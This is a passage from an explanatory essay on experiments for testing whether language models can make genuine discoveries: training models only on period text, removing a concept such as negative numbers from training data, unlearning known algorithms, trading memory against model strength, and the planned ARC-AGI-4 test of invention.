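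At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Several groups have built smaller models of this kind.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. According to Zhang, he described to it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of photons. Most of the time it failed, often just imitating the language of old physics books. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. That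 was a large hint, since thinking of the lift was part of the discovery.

The largest model described in any of these projects is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports a test of whether such models can learn to program, even though their training text predates digital computers. The test gave the models a few examples in the programming language Python and 100 tries at each new problem. They solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly as the models grew.

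The main confound is leakage of later text into the training data. A scanned book may carry the wrong date, or an old text may have a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but talkie could still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Hla's project had the same problem. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard version of its base model had been trained on some text from after 1900, so the project trained a stricter version.

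Researchers check whether later text leaked into the training data by measuring how well a model predicts descriptions of historical events. If the filter worked, predictions should get worse for events after the cutoff. They did for talkie on nearly 5,000 events from *The New York Times*, most sharply in the 1950s and 1960s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) adds a direct test of recall, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. These checks can catch widespread leakage but could easily miss a single paragraph about relativity that would spoil the experiment.

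Modern knowledge can also enter after the main training. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers while teaching it to hold a conversation, and after this training an earlier version wrote in bulleted lists. Asking a modern model to pretend it lacks this knowledge is no substitute, because pretending doesn't reliably remove the knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out.

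Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie that can serve as a control for general ability. It has the same design and used the same amount of computing, but was trained on web text. Talkie performed about as well as the twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the knowledge gap, and poor scans may explain some of what remains. In a separate experiment, models trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

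The twin can't serve as a control for discovery, because it has read about the discoveries. For discovery, the best comparison is with scientists of the period. Nearly every physicist alive in 1905 also failed to come up with special relativity, so one failure by a small model shows very little. A better test would use hundreds of modest discoveries from many different years. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, and dates each document by the latest time its text could have been written. Those models only analyse text, but the same dating rule would work for models that write it.

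Judges should also not rely on how plausible an answer sounds. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) describes a model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875, which called a computer a "hypertrophied lung". In the same study, two humanities scholars each mistook about 40 percent of genuine Victorian passages for machine writing.

The computing is cheap. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²² in total for talkie. An Nvidia H100 chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need about 14,000 hours, which costs $28,000 to $42,000 at $2 to $3 an hour. Old text is harder to get. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. By comparison, a Llama model from 2024 used 15 trillion.

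A cheaper option is to test existing models on discoveries made after their training ended. *InquiTree* (2026) does this with a pool of 30 papers and reports that models did worse on papers published after their cutoffs. That fits the idea that models rely on memory, but newer papers may simply be harder, and some of the cutoff dates are estimates. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) instead changes the training data, varying the share of "monofacts", or facts that appear only once. It concludes that this share is a key influence on how much a model can discover.

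If a model reliably sealed off from later work proposed something like special relativity with few hints, that would be strong evidence against Zahavy's view. If larger models made a growing number of modest discoveries but never produced a new theory, that would count against the view that pattern matching is enough. If successes involved long original arguments as often as short links between ideas, that would count against the view that a large memory can make up for weak connections.

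### Removing one idea

A reader of Andy Masley's blog proposed removing every mention of negative numbers from a training set, training a new model on the rest and testing whether it could produce the concept. Another reader objected that negative numbers grew out of debt, subtraction and zero, so people may have invented them by recombining those ideas.

A clear standard for success would help with that objection. Suppose that *a* + 3 = 0 and *b* + 2 = 0. A model that has never encountered a number below zero must first allow that *a* and *b* could exist. It can then find their product by multiplying the second equation by *a*, which gives *ab* + 2*a* = 0, and doubling the first, which gives 6 + 2*a* = 0, so *ab* must be 6. The model would then have discovered that the product of two negative numbers is positive, which is more than a new word for debt. But the equations reveal much of the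 solution, so the test should start with vaguer questions.

Building the filter would be difficult because "negative" also describes photographs and medical results, while temperatures, bank statements and computer code contain negative numbers without using the word. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) removes whole topics from training data. A person and a model choose its filter terms together, but it still reports trouble with ambiguous words and fuzzy boundaries. If the filter is too weak, some of the concept stays in the training data, but one that is too strict may also remove subtraction.

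Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, ran a narrower version of such a test in chess. They trained models on ordinary games but never adjusted the weights to predict a reply to check. One such model gave 48 percent of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 percent for a fully trained model. It evidently hadn't learned that a player must deal with a check. But when Marosi and Antal looked only at legal replies, the model's top choice matched the move played in the game 64 percent of the time, close to the fully trained model's 68 percent and well above the 30 percent expected by chance. Models trained only on games without checks did about as well. Other chess knowledge had therefore supplied much of the skill in choosing among legal replies.

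Once Marosi and Antal restored the missing lessons, the models learned the rule quickly. The most advanced ones needed less than 1 percent of the training that a new model would need, or 3 to 8 percent counting a warm-up period. As a control, the researchers taught a scrambled rule that was just as hard to learn from scratch. It took 2.4 to 16 times as much training, so the head start was specific to real chess. It was also narrow in places. Practice at answering knight checks, which a player can't block, raised one model's legal replies to such checks from 57 to 90 percent but didn't help when blocking was the only legal reply.

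*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can invent a rule rather than learn it quickly from examples. The researchers took three finished models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and trained them not to reveal one of 20 famous algorithms, a process called unlearning. They then set programming problems that needed that algorithm. Without hints, at least one model recovered 11 of the 20, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route. None recovered the other nine in 128 tries each. Those nine included Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices, which one model wrote 88 percent of the time when given step-by-step hints.

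Zhao and colleagues treat these results as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, because unlearning may leave traces of the algorithm behind. But unlearning can also damage a model's other abilities. After one model, Gemma, unlearned how to reverse a text-compression method, its score on a mathematics contest fell from 82 to 46 percent. Qwen's thinking model lost only a few points and failed on the same nine algorithms, so this damage can't fully explain the failures.

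In a milder test, the researchers left the models intact and only stopped them from writing the algorithm's name. Success fell by 23 percentage points on average. A person who couldn't say "Dijkstra" would presumably still remember the method, but these models seem to use the name to recall it.

A full experiment would need one model trained without negative numbers, one trained on everything, and one trained with the same amount of unrelated text removed. People who hadn't yet learned about negative numbers, most likely young children, could attempt the same questions. Researchers should also train each model on the test's format, as *Deep Ignorance* did after filtering out biology, to make sure a low score reflects missing knowledge. Retraining is affordable for small models, but Zhao and colleagues call the cost prohibitive for the kind they tested, let alone a leading system.

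If a model reinvented a concept missing from its training data after only vague hints, that would count against the view that concepts need a special human ability. If increasingly capable models kept failing, that would count against the view that pattern matching can match skilled human reasoning. To test the memory view, researchers could also remove related subjects, such as debt and temperature, from the training data. If the model did just as well without them, it can't have relied on a large store of related facts.

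### Trading memory against the model

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games show what happens when working memory changes and the model stays the same. The full experiment would test several models, from weak to strong, each with several sizes of memory. It could measure how much extra memory a weaker model needs to match a stronger one.

The tasks have to depend on stored facts. This rules out grid puzzles, because very small networks can solve some of them. An invented branch of medicine would work better, because no model could know the answers from training. Researchers could write a thousand, ten thousand or a million facts about made-up diseases and drugs, put them in a searchable store and ask a model for new treatments, without saying which facts to connect.

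The earlier formula for trading memory against connections predicts that a model half as likely to notice each link needs 2^((*d*−1)/*d*) times as much memory to find as many sets of *d* facts. It needs about 1.4 times as much for pairs and 1.7 times as much for chains of five. The formula assumes that the model tries every combination, so researchers should run the experiment both with and without a limit on tries.

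The test's designers also have to decide what a larger store contains. An experiment that adds only clutter to the same hundred possible discoveries measures how much harder the search becomes, while one in which the number of discoveries grows with the store measures the benefit of knowing more. The memory view is right only if that benefit outweighs the added difficulty of searching.

The human control would be specialists using the same store and search tool as the models. A second control would give each model the relevant facts side by side, to show whether it had failed to find them or to connect them. The main confound is that memory software can do some of the reasoning, as when a model writes a route-finding program to search its options. Every model and specialist should therefore get the same plain search tool.

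Running Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of effort with two kinds of memory cost about $359,000, according to ARC Prize. A test of five models with four memory sizes, run three times each, would take 60 runs and cost $1 million to $3 million at those prices. Short text problems should cost much less. More memory can also save money. On the games that Astra solved with both kinds of memory, it used 49 percent fewer tokens when it kept its reasoning.

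A large memory can't make up for weak connections between ideas if, as its memory grows, the weak model's score levels off below what the strong model scores with a small memory. If a large memory brings even weak models up to the specialists' level, critics will find it hard to argue that models need a different kind of thinking. And if stronger models do no better than weak ones with the same memory, better pattern matching isn't producing better reasoning.

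### Asking for new ideas

The next ARC test, ARC-AGI-4, is meant to measure invention directly. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and is aiming it at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. After Astra's results in September, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate "open-ended innovation" and AI that improves itself. It acknowledged that ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and goals and doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Neither account explains how ARC Prize will decide whether an idea is new.

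Earlier ARC tests used problems that were easy for people and hard for AI. Chollet has said that general AI will have arrived when nobody can create such problems any more. This approach doesn't work well for testing invention, because most people seldom invent anything important. The control group should therefore be specialists with the same background material, time and tools as the AI, and judges shouldn't know who wrote which idea.

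Judges can still be wrong about which ideas are good. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes scoring ideas by what scientists later did with them. The model gets only sources from before a certain date, though this can't remove any later knowledge already in its weights. Scientists also neglect good ideas. Hardly anyone followed up the link between fish oil and Raynaud's, so it would have scored poorly on this measure.

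The main confound is that an idea may be new to the judges but not to the model, whose training data may include an obscure paper with the same proposal. A careful search for earlier versions would reduce this risk, as would setting the problems in an invented world. Checking the ideas would probably take the most work. If three experts each spent an hour on each of 200 ideas, that would take 600 hours, and laboratory tests would take far more work.

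In *The Value of Not Knowing*, a model ignorant of a topic supplies the seed of an idea, which suggests also comparing the ideas of ignorant and well-read models. If the ignorant models regularly produced better ideas, supporters of the memory view would have to explain why knowing more had hurt.

If critics agreed beforehand on what counts as new, and models' ideas then passed tests set in advance as often as specialists' ideas did, that would be evidence against the claim that invention needs more than pattern matching. Zero scores at a test's launch would be weak evidence that pattern matching is not enough, given how quickly models mastered ARC-AGI-3. Scores that stayed near zero for years while models improved at everything else would be much stronger evidence.
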